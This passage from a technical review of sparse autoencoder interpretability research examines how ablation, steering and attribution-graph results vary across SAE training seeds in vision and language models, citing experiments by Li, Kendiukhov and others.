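Some pairs might fail because the matching chose the wrong partner or because the second SAE splits the latent into several parts. To test this, Li built two kinds of replacement from the second SAE. The first used a greedy search to choose up to eight latents, adding at each step the one that brought the total closest to the original latent's contribution. The second used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights, to fit a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE. Li fitted both on separate images and then ran the same output test on them.

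| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | DINOv2 layer 6 | SigLIP layer 11 | DINOv2 layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single match | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Greedy search, up to 8 latents | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Ridge regression, all latents | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |

The replacements fixed few failures, and hardly any among weak matches. With ridge regression, only 2 of 2,048 weak matches passed at DINOv2 layer 6, 4 of 1,222 at SigLIP layer 11 and 11 of 544 at DINOv2 layer 11. For most weak matches, the greedy search added no latents, because none in the second dictionary brought the total noticeably closer to the original contribution. A badly chosen counterpart therefore probably doesn't explain most failures.

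This result is compatible with the finding of Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space. Given that overlap, a combination of latents from one run should be able to approximate the direction of a latent from another, but an ablation also depends on coefficients. Ridge regression gives each latent one fixed weight for all images, while the latents' coefficients change from patch to patch. To replace the original latent, the weighted sum has to match its coefficient on every patch, and everything that points in other directions has to cancel. Fixed weights fail even for the two dictionaries turned by 45 degrees, because the weights that reproduce the removal of $a_1$ differ from one activation to the next.

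The two results are compatible because a group of latents can span the same region in both runs without containing a substitute for any one member. Removing a whole group from each dictionary and comparing the effects would test the group claim more directly, but Li didn't run that experiment. The finding about shared regions also comes from TopK SAEs on GPT-2, so it may not apply to these image models.

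### Comparing the removals before running the later layers

Each ablation begins with a subtraction at the layer where the SAE sits, and Li uses this to predict the outcome more cheaply. On one vector, the latent contributes $z\,d$ and its match contributes $z'd'$, where $z$ and $z'$ are the coefficients and $d$ and $d'$ are directions of length 1. (A common scaling factor cancels.) The squared distance between the two contributions is

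$$\lVert z'd' - z\,d \rVert^2 = z^2 + z'^2 - 2zz'c$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine. Summing over all vectors and dividing by $\sum z^2$ gives the layer error:

$$\frac{\sum z^2 + \sum z'^2 - 2c\sum zz'}{\sum z^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\sum z'^2}{\sum z^2}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sum zz'}{\sqrt{\sum z^2 \sum z'^2}}$$

Here $r$ compares the overall size of the two sets of coefficients, and $\rho$ is the cosine between them. The cosine is 1 if the latents fire on the same vectors in the same proportions and 0 if they never fire together.

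Take a pair with $c = 0.95$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $r = 1$. The directions are only about 18 degrees apart and the coefficients agree well, but the layer error is

$$1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.29$$

which is above the bound of 0.25. The two small differences combine, since either one alone would leave the error at 0.2 or below.

Rescaling the match's coefficients doesn't help. For given values of $c$ and $\rho$, the layer error is lowest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. In the example that is 0.27, which still fails. To reach 0.25, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.866. At the usual matching threshold, a cosine of 0.7, the error can't fall below 0.51 even if the two latents fire identically. A cosine that low may show that two latents are related, but it is far too low to expect their ablations to be interchangeable.

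### How well the cheaper comparison predicts the result

Li compared two rules for predicting whether a pair passes the output test. The cosine rule requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. Li fitted those thresholds on the development setting and then froze them. The layer rule, which Li added after seeing the results, requires a layer error of at most 0.25 on a separate set of images.

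| Of 2,560 pairs | DINOv2 layer 6 | SigLIP layer 11 | DINOv2 layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions, cosine rule | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Wrong predictions, layer rule | 34 | 23 | 34 |
| Pairs whose output result differs between two halves of the images | 28 | 41 | 46 |

The layer rule misclassifies roughly 1% of pairs, about as often as the output test gives different results on two halves of the same image set. These low rates are slightly less impressive than they look at DINOv2 layer 6, where predicting that every pair fails would be wrong for only 12% of pairs. The rule is still useful there. On 500 fresh images, it wrongly accepted 8 failing pairs and wrongly rejected 34 of the 316 that passed.

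Because Li devised the layer rule after seeing the results, its performance on new data matters more than the counts in the table. On the fresh images, with a threshold of 0.246 fitted on the development setting, the rule made 42, 27 and 28 errors in the three settings, compared with 65, 56 and 81 for the cosine rule. It also made fewer errors on a second sample of 128 latents from each SAE. Both checks reuse the same SAEs, so they don't show how the rule would do on newly trained ones.

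A rule that uses only the coefficients, through $\rho$, made 41, 57 and 45 errors on the fresh images, so it matched or beat the cosine rule. After matching, then, researchers learn at least as much from comparing when two latents fire as from measuring their cosines more precisely. Direction is still relevant, since the matching had already picked partners with similar directions.

The case for running the full output test is weaker than the case for looking beyond cosines. Before scoring the main settings, Li set a criterion that the output test's agreement with itself across two halves of the images should exceed its agreement with the cosine rule by a clear margin. The test met this criterion in only one setting, by a single pair, and in none on the fresh images.

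Still, similar changes at the SAE's layer can lead to different outputs. Li picked eight pairs on which the layer rule and the output test had consistently disagreed and scored them on 250 new images. The disagreement clearly persisted for one pair, at DINOv2 layer 11. Its layer error was 0.178, well within the layer rule's limit, but its output error was 0.451. The match's effect on the output was only about 7% larger than the original latent's, so most of the error came from a difference in the pattern of the change, and no single image accounted for it. Six of the other seven pairs had originally failed the layer rule but passed the output test, because later layers shrank the difference.

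### How far the numbers generalize

The pass rates come from SAEs that differ from most of those used on language models. At DINOv2 layer 6, 9% of the dictionary is active on each vector, compared with 0.4% in the main GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues. Since the pass rate was lowest where the SAEs were densest, 12% is probably a poor estimate of the pass rate for sparser dictionaries.

The training data are also limited. The 4,000 images provide about a million DINOv2 vectors, and training used each one about 80 times. More images might improve agreement, as more text did in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments. But all five SAEs in a setting trained on the same images, which might make them more alike than SAEs trained on separate samples. It is unclear which effect is larger.

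Li's confidence intervals measure variation between latents but not between training runs. The interval for the 12% figure, 9.6% to 14.2%, treats the five SAEs as fixed. Grouping the pairs by their first SAE gives 55 to 76 passes out of 512 in each group at layer 6, so no single run accounts for the result, though five runs is a small sample.

The output error is also relative to the latent's own effect, so a latent that barely changes the output counts as much as one that changes it a lot. The pass rate is therefore a share of sampled latents and doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour carries over. The experiment comes from a single-author preprint, and no other group appears to have repeated it.

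### Similar tests in language models

A related method, called a substitution test, replaces a latent's contribution with that of its match and measures how much the output changes. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) used it on the language models GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*. They matched latents between layers of the same model, so their results don't measure the effect of the training seed.

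Cao and colleagues match latents by the activations on which each fires most strongly, weighted by the latent's coefficients, rather than by decoder directions. They measure the distance between two latents with optimal transport, which finds the least movement needed to turn one collection of activations into the other. They prove that small changes in the collections produce only small changes in this distance, and they mention retraining as one source of such changes. The proof doesn't establish that the changes caused by retraining are small.

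Their substitution scores barely distinguish good matches from bad ones. As a separate check, they had a language model compare short descriptions of the paired latents. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, it rated 68.2% of their method's pairs as similar, compared with 8.6% for a method based on attribution, but the next-token losses after substitution were 3.775 and 3.785. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2-2B, 58.6% of their method's pairs were rated similar, compared with 17.2% for another method, but the other method had a very slightly lower loss.

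The likely reason is again that the loss is an average, which hides the effect of rarely active latents. Li's output error avoids this by dividing by the latent's own effect, and substitution could use the same correction. When a latent's effect is small, replacing it with its match changes the output by roughly the difference between the two ablation effects. Dividing the square of that change by the squared effect of ablating the original latent would then give a score close to Li's.

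Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 benchmark that comes closer to what is needed. It uses ablation and substitution tests to compare methods for matching latents across seeds, including cosine similarity and optimal transport. Gerasimov and colleagues don't report its results, and there doesn't appear to be a published pass rate for language models comparable to Li's.

In the meantime, we can make a rough estimate from the layer error, using the median activation correlation of 0.90 that Lim and colleagues found for stable latents in Pythia-70M. For rarely active latents, this correlation is close to $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.9$, a pair can meet the 0.25 bound only if its decoder cosine is at least 0.96, so many latents that count as stable at 0.7 could still fail. This estimate applies only to the SAE's own layer. The later layers of a language model might shrink or enlarge the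 difference, as they do in the image models.

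## Steering results across training seeds

Steering adds a direction to the activation while the model runs, to change the output in a chosen way. Ablation results often depend on the seed because two similar latents can fire differently. Most steering methods avoid that problem by adding the same vector on every input, but the dictionary still affects which vector they add.

### How the dictionary enters a steering vector

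Building a steering vector means choosing a set $S$ of latents, combining their directions $d_i$ with weights $w_i$, and setting a strength $\lambda$:

$$v = \sum_{i \in S} w_i d_i, \qquad h' = h + \lambda v$$

Researchers usually choose which latents to steer with by comparing two sets of prompts. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which steers the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, compares 600 highly toxic prompts with 300 mild ones and keeps the ten latents whose mean coefficients differ most. A new training seed can change the list, because the retrained dictionary may lack one of the ten latents or split it in two, or another latent may have a larger difference.

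A change in which latents rank highest doesn't necessarily make steering worse. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the highest-ranked latents aren't always the most effective, and that latents pointing close to a probe's direction for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes latents that mainly respond to the input from latents that mainly affect the output. Ranking by activation can favour latents that mainly respond to the input, which may have little effect when used for steering.

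Steering results also depend on the steering strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the strength a latent needs correlates with how many other directions in the dictionary lie close to its own. The rank correlation reached 0.546 in absolute value on Gemma-2 models, but only 0.266 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If a study steers every latent at the same strength, a dictionary may score badly only because its latents need a higher one.

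For a single latent, steering should carry over to another dictionary more easily than ablation. Li notes that the same comparison of two effects applies to steering. If two latents have directions of length 1 with cosine $c$, and both vectors get the same strength, the squared distance between them, relative to the squared size of the first, is $2 - 2c$. The earlier example pair, with a decoder cosine of 0.95 and an ablation error of 0.29 at the SAE's layer, would have a steering error of only 0.10. At a cosine of 0.7, however, the steering error is 0.60, so the usual matching threshold is too loose here as well. (Some methods clamp a latent to a fixed value instead of adding a fixed vector, and for those the coefficients matter again.)

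Difference in means needs no dictionary. It subtracts the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on the other:

$$v_{DM} = \bar{h}_+ - \bar{h}_-$$

The result depends on the prompts, but no SAE seed can affect it. The two methods are more closely related than they look. Suppose a researcher used every latent in the dictionary and weighted each by the difference in its mean coefficient, $\Delta_i$. The decoder's constant term cancels, which leaves

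$$\sum_i \Delta_i d_i = \bar{\hat{h}}_+ - \bar{\hat{h}}_-$$

If a steering vector is the difference between two mean reconstructions, any dictionary that reconstructs both means well will give almost the same vector, whatever its seed. The seed matters because researchers keep only a few latents. The resulting vectors can point in quite different directions from those built directly from mean activations. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), the cosine between the two was 0.46 for an instruction to write in German and 0.52 for Italian, or angles of about 60 degrees.

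Researchers disagree about whether SAEs steer models better than simpler methods. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that scores fluency, instruction-following and the presence of the intended concept, found that difference in means significantly outperformed SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Neither result is much evidence about retraining unless someone repeats the comparison with newly trained SAEs.

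### Fifteen dictionaries, one task

In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) made that comparison on AION-1, an open model with about 314 million parameters that estimates galaxy properties from images and catalogue data. One of its inputs is a mask that marks which pixels belong to a detected object. When Kendiukhov moved the mask by 25 pixels without changing the image, the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness in one colour band changed by a median of 79%, and the median estimate fell from 6.71 to 1.55 units.

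Misplacing the mask lowers the brightness estimate, and the steering task is to restore the estimate without moving the mask. Kendiukhov added a vector to the activations at the sixth of the encoder's twelve blocks and measured recovery, the share of the drop in the estimate that the vector reversed. Recovery is 100% if the estimate returns to its value under the correct mask.

The 15 dictionaries are BatchTopK SAEs trained on the same 576,000 activations, half recorded with correct masks and half with displaced ones. Nine cover every combination of three widths (2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents) and three values of $k$ (16, 32 and 64). The other six add two more seeds for each width at $k = 32$. Kendiukhov built a vector from the latents in each dictionary that fired much more under correct masks than under displaced ones, then tested it on 192 other galaxies.

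Longer vectors steer more strongly, so Kendiukhov scaled every vector to the length of the difference-in-means vector and fixed the strength in advance. Otherwise, a vector could do well because of its strength rather than its direction. At higher strengths, even a random vector recovered 48% of the lost brightness.

At the fixed strength, a random vector recovered 13.4% and difference in means recovered 64.3%. The 15 dictionaries recovered between 26.0% and 74.7%, with a median of 52.2%. All of them beat the random vector, so their latents carried relevant information, but only two beat difference in means. Vectors from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, recovered between 68.1% and 73.4%. Only one dictionary beat PCA when PCA used as many components as that dictionary had active latents.

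The repeated runs at $k = 32$ isolate the seed:

| Latents | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 62.8% | 63.9% | 45.5% | 4.9% in all three |
| 8,192 | 31.5% | 26.0% | 34.2% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| 32,768 | 54.2% | 69.7% | 52.2% | 4.8% to 5.1% |

At the smallest width, two of the three runs recover nearly as much as difference in means, and the third recovers 18.8 points less than difference in means. All three leave the same share of variance unexplained and have 99.9% of their latents active, so someone choosing among them by these usual scores would have no reason to avoid the third.

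Across the whole set, lower reconstruction error did not go with better steering either. The dictionary with the lowest error recovered 53.5%. The best steering result came from the dictionary with the highest error, in which only 10.5% of latents were ever active. The correlation between unexplained variance and recovery across all 15 dictionaries is about 0.33. Poorer reconstruction therefore went with slightly better steering, but 15 dictionaries are too few to support a firm conclusion.

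### How the seed can change the verdict

Suppose three groups each trained one SAE with 32,768 latents and $k = 32$ and compared it with difference in means. The group with seed 1 would report that the SAE won by 5.4 points, while the other two would report that it lost by 10.1 and 12.1 points. All three could have run the experiment correctly, and testing more galaxies wouldn't settle the disagreement.

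At 8,192 latents, by contrast, all three groups would report a loss of at least 30 points, and the seeds differ by only 8.2 points. Kendiukhov's conclusion that a causal evaluation based on one seed is uninformative about dictionaries therefore goes too far for this width. Relying on a single seed is a serious problem when the claimed difference is no larger than the variation between runs.

The best result in the experiment, 74.7% recovery, comes from a single training run. Kendiukhov trained only one dictionary with 32,768 latents and $k = 16$. It beat difference in means by 10.4 points, but scores for the three seeds at the same width and $k = 32$ span 17.5 points. It is also the highest of 15 scores, so luck probably contributed, and a retrained version would be likely to score lower. The effect of $k$ is also unclear. As $k$ rises from 16 to 64, recovery rises from 38.7% to 63.0% at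 the smallest width but falls from 74.7% to 36.4% at the largest, and each of these four figures comes from a single run.

Some of the variation may come from how Kendiukhov chose the latents. A large gap in activation shows that a latent responds to the mask, but adding its direction may not change the brightness estimate. The responsive latents may happen to affect the output in some seeds but not others. Choosing latents by their measured effect on the output might reduce the variation between seeds, but the experiment doesn't test this.

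The evidence also comes from one model, one layer and one task, with three seeds per width. Training on Kendiukhov's hardware gives different results even with the same seed, so the seed doesn't account for all the variation between runs. This hardly matters to someone retraining an SAE, who would face both sources of variation. According to the paper, a language model wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text under Kendiukhov's direction. The paper also describes automated checks of the reported numbers against the stored results, but these can't replace replication by another group.

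Language-model benchmarks may be less sensitive to the seed because they average over many concepts; AxBench, for example, draws on a set of 500. Much of the change will cancel in the average if a new seed makes some concepts easier to steer and others harder, but not if it produces a dictionary that is worse for most concepts. Kendiukhov's single task can't distinguish these cases, so the 18-point spread isn't a reliable estimate of the error in a benchmark average.

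### A penalty that improves both stability and steering

A training method that makes dictionaries more alike across seeds might also make steering more reliable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* appears to offer an example. It adds an L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to the training loss of TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Because the decoder directions have a fixed length, the penalty acts only on the encoder.

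A latent counts as live if its encoder row and decoder column have a cosine similarity above 0.1. With three seeds, the share of live latents that met the strict encoder-and-decoder test rose from under 2% to about 35%. The mean cosine similarity with the nearest latent in another run rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

For the steering test, the researchers drew 300 live latents at random from an SAE without the penalty and 300 from one with it, both with $k = 40$. A language model wrote a description of each latent. The researchers then added each described latent's direction at a fixed strength of 5 while Pythia continued three prompts, and a second language model judged whether the text had moved towards the described concept. Steering succeeded in 57 of 900 trials (6.3%) without the penalty and 72 of 555 (13.0%) with it.

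The second total is smaller because the study excluded 115 of the 300 latents from the penalized SAE. These had no valid description, so the judge had no concept to look for. If all of them counted as failures, the success rate would be 72 out of 900, or 8.0%, which is close to the 6.3% without the penalty. That could understate the rate, because some might have steered the model towards something nobody had described. But the doubling applies only to latents that the language model could describe, and the penalty reduced their share of live latents.

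Even if the improvement is real, greater stability may not have caused it. Stability can't improve steering by itself. If everyone trained with the same seed, data and hardware settings, they could all get the same dictionary, but its latents would steer no better than before. The penalty must therefore have changed the latents in some way that affects steering, and perhaps stability too.

Dictionary size is the obvious candidate. The unpenalized SAE had 16,384 live latents and the penalized one had 1,699. Smaller dictionaries often agree better across seeds, though not always. In one family of SAEs, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found a match in another run for 91.8% of latents at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. (The largest SAE also had twice as many active latents, which may account for part of the drop.)

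The weight-regularization study suggests that much of the benefit may come from the SAE's smaller size. Its initial hypothesis was that the penalty would improve steering by making directions more nearly perpendicular, but at $k = 40$ the average cosine between live directions barely changed, from 0.043 to 0.042. The study therefore attributes the steering result to the removal of weak or redundant latents. A comparison with an unpenalized SAE of about 1,700 latents would test this explanation, but the study leaves it to future work.

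Another useful test would be whether latents that recur across seeds steer better than latents in the same dictionary that fire equally often but don't recur. If they do, stability would at least be a good sign of steerability. The weight-regularization study sampled at random from the live latents and doesn't report this comparison. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents did more damage to the model's predictions, which makes the idea plausible, but removing a latent can damage predictions even if adding its direction steers the model poorly.

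Other attempts to improve stability give less reason to expect better interventions. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrain each latent's encoder row and decoder column to have an inner product of 1, which makes dictionaries from different seeds more similar on Gemma-2-2B. They also tested whether ablating latents could stop a classifier from relying on a misleading clue, such as gender when predicting a person's profession. On Pythia-160M, their method beat standard training at every sparsity level. On Gemma-2-2B, standard training did slightly better with up to about 110 active latents per token, and their method did better above that.

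This test uses ablation, so it doesn't directly contradict the steering result, but it shows that greater stability and more useful latents don't always go together. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar when they built dictionaries from latents that recurred across runs. These dictionaries remained competitive with a standard SAE on SAEBench, but their greater stability brought no clear general gain in usefulness.

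### Steering on larger language models

No published experiment appears to repeat a steering test on a larger language model using SAEs trained from different seeds. Several studies vary something other than the seed and could be mistaken for such an experiment.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) tested steering with 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), five SAE designs and six sparsity levels. Because the study did not repeat any combination with another seed, a difference between two particular SAEs could come from their designs or from chance in training. Patterns that hold across many combinations are less likely to be due to chance.

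Some other work reuses public, pretrained SAEs. The error bars in *A Coin Flip Per Token* show variation between texts generated with the same SAE. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) compares SAEs of different widths to check how its results depend on the SAE. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) trains nine SAEs, but at different places in the model.

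*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrains an SAE on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Across five seeds, an average of 93.3% of latents had a match above 0.7. According to the paper, agreement is probably high because the dictionary has only 15 latents and describes whole sentences. The test supports the paper's list of reasoning steps, but it can't show how steering would vary across seeds with the much larger dictionaries that most studies use.

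### Resampling the prompts instead of the dictionary

A paper may also report stability "across seeds" when the seeds are not SAE training seeds. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) steer at several layers using public SAEs. They look for edges, which are pairs of latents in neighbouring SAE layers that fire on the same inputs, point in compatible directions and occur together more often on prompts showing the target behaviour. The steering vector at each layer is the unweighted average of the directions of all latents in that layer that belong to at least one of the top 30 edges.

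To test stability, they drew the prompts again with two random seeds and rebuilt the vectors for Gemma-2-2B from the same dictionaries:

| | Toxicity | Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of edges | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Overlap of latents | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Reduction in the behaviour score | 0.175 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.003 |

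Overlap here means the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The vectors match much more closely across the two draws than the edges do, particularly for sycophancy, and the change in behaviour is nearly the same in both.

Averaging explains how this can happen. Suppose each vector is the average of $n$ directions of length 1, any two different directions have cosine $c$, and the two vectors have a share $f$ of their latents in common. The cosine between the vectors is then

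$$\cos(v, v') = \frac{c + f(1-c)/n}{c + (1-c)/n}$$

Averaging $n$ latent directions keeps the part they all share, while the parts specific to each latent shrink as $n$ grows. In the toxicity experiments, 30 edges involved 33 latents across four layers, or about eight per layer. If $n = 8$ and any two different latents have a cosine of $c = 0.2$, two averages that share three quarters of their latents have a cosine of 0.92. Two averages with no latents in common still have a cosine of 0.67, which rises to 0.89 with 32 latents in each average.

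This works only if the chosen latents point partly in the same direction. If they are perpendicular, $c$ is zero and the cosine equals $f$, so averaging more latents does not make up for those that changed.

Averaging could reduce the effect of retraining for the same reason. Two dictionaries may divide a concept differently, but if the selected latents all point partly in a common direction, their averages can be similar even when individual latents don't match one-to-one. The shared regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found among unstable latents make this plausible, though a region of several hundred dimensions can contain many different averages.

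The CircuitSteer test is much easier to pass than a test with retrained SAEs, because any latent selected in both draws has exactly the same direction. After retraining, even a good match points in a slightly different direction, and some latents have no match. Kendiukhov's vectors also combined several latents, yet recovery varied by up to 18.4 points, so averaging may help but doesn't guarantee stable steering.

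Agreement also depends on which prompts the vectors are built from. The cosines of 0.90 and 0.97 each come from one pair of draws, averaged over layers. When Saadatinia and colleagues compared random resplits with their original vectors, the cosine was 0.83 for toxicity and 0.77 for sycophancy. With another set of contrasting prompts from the same source, the sycophancy cosine fell to 0.45, and the method lowered sycophancy by 0.014 instead of 0.070. With unrelated web text as the contrast, the method no longer reduced sycophancy.

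Saadatinia and colleagues also replaced the trained SAEs with random projections, which shows how much each task depends on the dictionary. At the same strength on Gemma-2-2B, the random version reduced toxicity by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full method. On sycophancy, the text became too degraded to give a usable result. Toxicity would therefore be a poor choice for testing retrained SAEs on this model, since an effect that mostly remains with random directions would probably remain with a new seed too.

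## Circuits and attribution graphs across training seeds

Ablation and steering experiments usually test latents one layer at a time. Researchers also use dictionaries to trace how latents at one layer affect latents at later layers and, through them, the model's output. This produces a circuit, usually drawn with latents as nodes and estimated effects as edges. Every edge between latents at different layers depends on two dictionaries, so retraining with a new seed can change the latent at either end.

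### How researchers build a circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced the practice in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They start from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number $m$ computed from the model's output, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". For each latent, they ask how much $m$ would change on the first prompt if the latent's coefficient $a$ took the value it has on the second. Running the model again for every latent would take too long, so they estimate the effect from a derivative:

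$$\widehat{IE}(a) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{patch} - a_{clean})$$

A single derivative underestimates some effects in early layers, so they average derivatives at ten points between the two values. They keep the latents whose average effect exceeds a threshold, then select edges similarly. The part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct gets its own node, called an error node.

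To score a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average value and measure how much of the model's performance remains:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, in which every node has its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model. On tasks that require a verb to agree with its subject, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 for most of that of Gemma-2-2B. (These scores leave out the first third of the circuit, where nodes tend to process specific words that the test prompts may not contain.)

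The diagrams that people read are smaller and explain less of the model's behavior. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have", Marks and colleagues chose a threshold that left 86 nodes for Pythia-70M and 223 for Gemma-2-2B, both with a faithfulness of 0.21. They interpret the Pythia circuit as a short algorithm in which some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundaries of the relative clause, and others promote the matching verb form.

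An attribution graph estimates the effect of one latent on another directly. In the paper on attribution graphs, Li computes it between two neighbouring layers. Increasing the coefficient of latent $i$ at the earlier layer moves the activation along its direction $d_i$. The model's next block turns a small movement $d_i$ into $Jd_i$, where $J$ is the matrix of the block's derivatives. Encoder row $e_j$ at the later layer then reads off how much the score of latent $j$ changes, which is $e_j^\top J d_i$. For all pairs at once, this gives

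$$W = EJD$$

where $D$ holds the earlier SAE's decoder directions and $E$ the later SAE's encoder rows. With 16,384 latents in each dictionary, $W$ has about 268 million entries. Researchers normally keep only the entries between active latents, and if 32 latents are active at each layer, that leaves 1,024. The derivatives depend on the input, so each token has its own graph.

### When one dictionary's graph determines another's

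The formula has one part that doesn't depend on any dictionary, namely $J$. Li uses this to prove that a graph can transfer exactly between two dictionaries even if their latents don't match one-to-one. Suppose every earlier-layer direction in run A is a combination of directions in run B, with the weights collected in a matrix $M$, so that $D_A = D_B M$. Suppose also that the later-layer encoder rows in A are combinations of those in B, with weights $N$, so that $E_A = N E_B$. Substituting both into the formula for A's graph gives

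$$W_A = N\,(E_B J D_B)\,M$$

The term in brackets is B's graph, so $N$ and $M$ are enough to convert it into A's. Since the model's derivatives are the same in both runs, rewriting the directions at each end rewrites the graph. This works even if the two dictionaries have different numbers of latents.

One-to-one matching can underestimate an edge when a latent in A combines several directions in B. Suppose a latent in A has the direction $0.707\,b_1 + 0.707\,b_2$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are perpendicular directions in B. Both runs have the same latent at the later layer, and its edges from $b_1$ and $b_2$ are 0.6 and 0.4. The edge from A's latent is then $0.707 \times 0.6 + 0.707 \times 0.4 = 0.707$. If we match A's latent to $b_1$ alone, we predict only $0.707 \times 0.6 = 0.42$, because we leave out the contribution through $b_2$.

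The theorem assumes that the combinations are exact, which they won't be for real SAEs. Li also proves that the error is bounded by how badly the combinations fit, but only an experiment can show how well they fit in practice.

### Transferring graphs between runs

The experiment uses Li's eight pairs of Pythia-70M SAEs, trained on layers 3 and 4. Each SAE has 16,384 latents, with 32 active on each token, and was trained on about 200 million activations. Six runs differ in both starting weights and data order, and the other two differ only in data order.

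To transfer a graph from one run to another, Li wrote each decoder direction and encoder row of the first run as a sparse combination of those in the second. A greedy search added vectors, with positive weights only, until the combination had a cosine of 0.9 with the original or contained 32 vectors. Li then measured how much of the first run's graph the transferred version reproduced on 1,024 token positions:

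$$s = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert W_t - \widehat{W}_t \rVert_F^2}{\sum_t \lVert W_t \rVert_F^2}$$

The double bars with the subscript $F$ mean that all entries are squared and added up. A score of 1 is perfect, and predicting zero for every edge scores 0.

| Part of the first run's graph | Latents kept in the second run | One-to-one, different seeds | Sparse combinations, different seeds | Sparse combinations, data order only |
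|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | All | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Active latents | All | not reported | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Active latents | Active only | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Across the whole graph, few latents have a close copy in the other run, but sparse combinations of that run's directions come close to many of the rest. On a separate sample, the score rose steadily with the number of vectors allowed, from 0.25 with one to 0.40 with four and 0.57 with 32. Since the score was still rising at 32, the most allowed, the extra latents aren't just a few obvious fragments of a split latent.

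The fits are also much worse at the later layer. Li's search reached the required cosine for 71% of decoder directions, with a median of five vectors, but for only 24% of encoder rows. An edge needs both fits, so poor encoder fits probably account for much of what is missing from the whole graph.

Combining many vectors lets the method partly fit any target, and Li measured this effect. Random combinations of the same size scored below 0.003. When Li randomly rotated the second dictionary and fitted the combinations again, the score was 0.13. Most of the 0.57 therefore reflects real similarity between the runs, although some comes from the flexibility of the fit.

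The score of 0.85 covers only edges between latents that are active in the first run, while the score of 0.57 covers the whole graph and counts latents that almost never fire equally. Frequently active latents probably transfer better, which would fit Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents fire less often.

Two researchers with different dictionaries could get different graphs even when the transfer score is high. Li needs both dictionaries and the fitted combinations between them to compute one graph from the other. A researcher with only the second dictionary would see that dictionary's latents and edges.

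### What is lost when each run keeps only its active latents

The last row of the table is the most relevant to published attribution graphs, which normally show only active latents. The score falls from 0.85 when the second run keeps all its latents to 0.47 when it keeps only its active ones. At 0.47, the remaining error is about 73% of the size of the graph. The advantage over one-to-one matching also shrinks, from 0.35 on the whole graph to 0.11.

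The theorem explains why. The transfer still works with only active latents if the combinations never use an inactive latent of the second run, but in practice they often do. In the example above, if $b_2$ falls just below the TopK cutoff on some token, it disappears from B's graph and the predicted edge drops from 0.707 to 0.42, even though the directions and the model haven't changed.

Li tested whether the lost part lies near the cutoff by adding inactive latents back to the second run's graph. The tenth of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random tenth. But a tenth of the inactive latents is about 1,635 per layer, roughly 50 times the number of active ones. The loss is therefore concentrated near the cutoff, but these results don't show that adding only a few of the closest latents would recover it.

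For the two runs that differ only in data order, the score still falls from 0.85 to 0.51. They began with identical dictionaries, but by the end of training only 30% of latents at layer 3 had a counterpart in the other run at a cosine similarity of 0.9. Between runs with different starting weights, that share rose during training and reached 20%. It might have risen further with longer training, since the public SAEs for the same model and layers were trained on about 40 times as much text. Li's transfer scores may therefore be lower than those of fully trained SAEs would be.

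The effect may also be specific to TopK. Even within one dictionary, ablating one latent at layer 3 in Li's SAEs changed which latents were active at layer 4 in 92% of cases, and latents that became active or inactive made up 79% of the squared change in coefficients. In a public pair of ReLU SAEs, whose coefficients don't jump at a cutoff, such latents made up only 5%. The Pythia circuits of Marks and colleagues use ReLU SAEs, so they might lose less when transferred between seeds, but Li tested transfer only on TopK SAEs.

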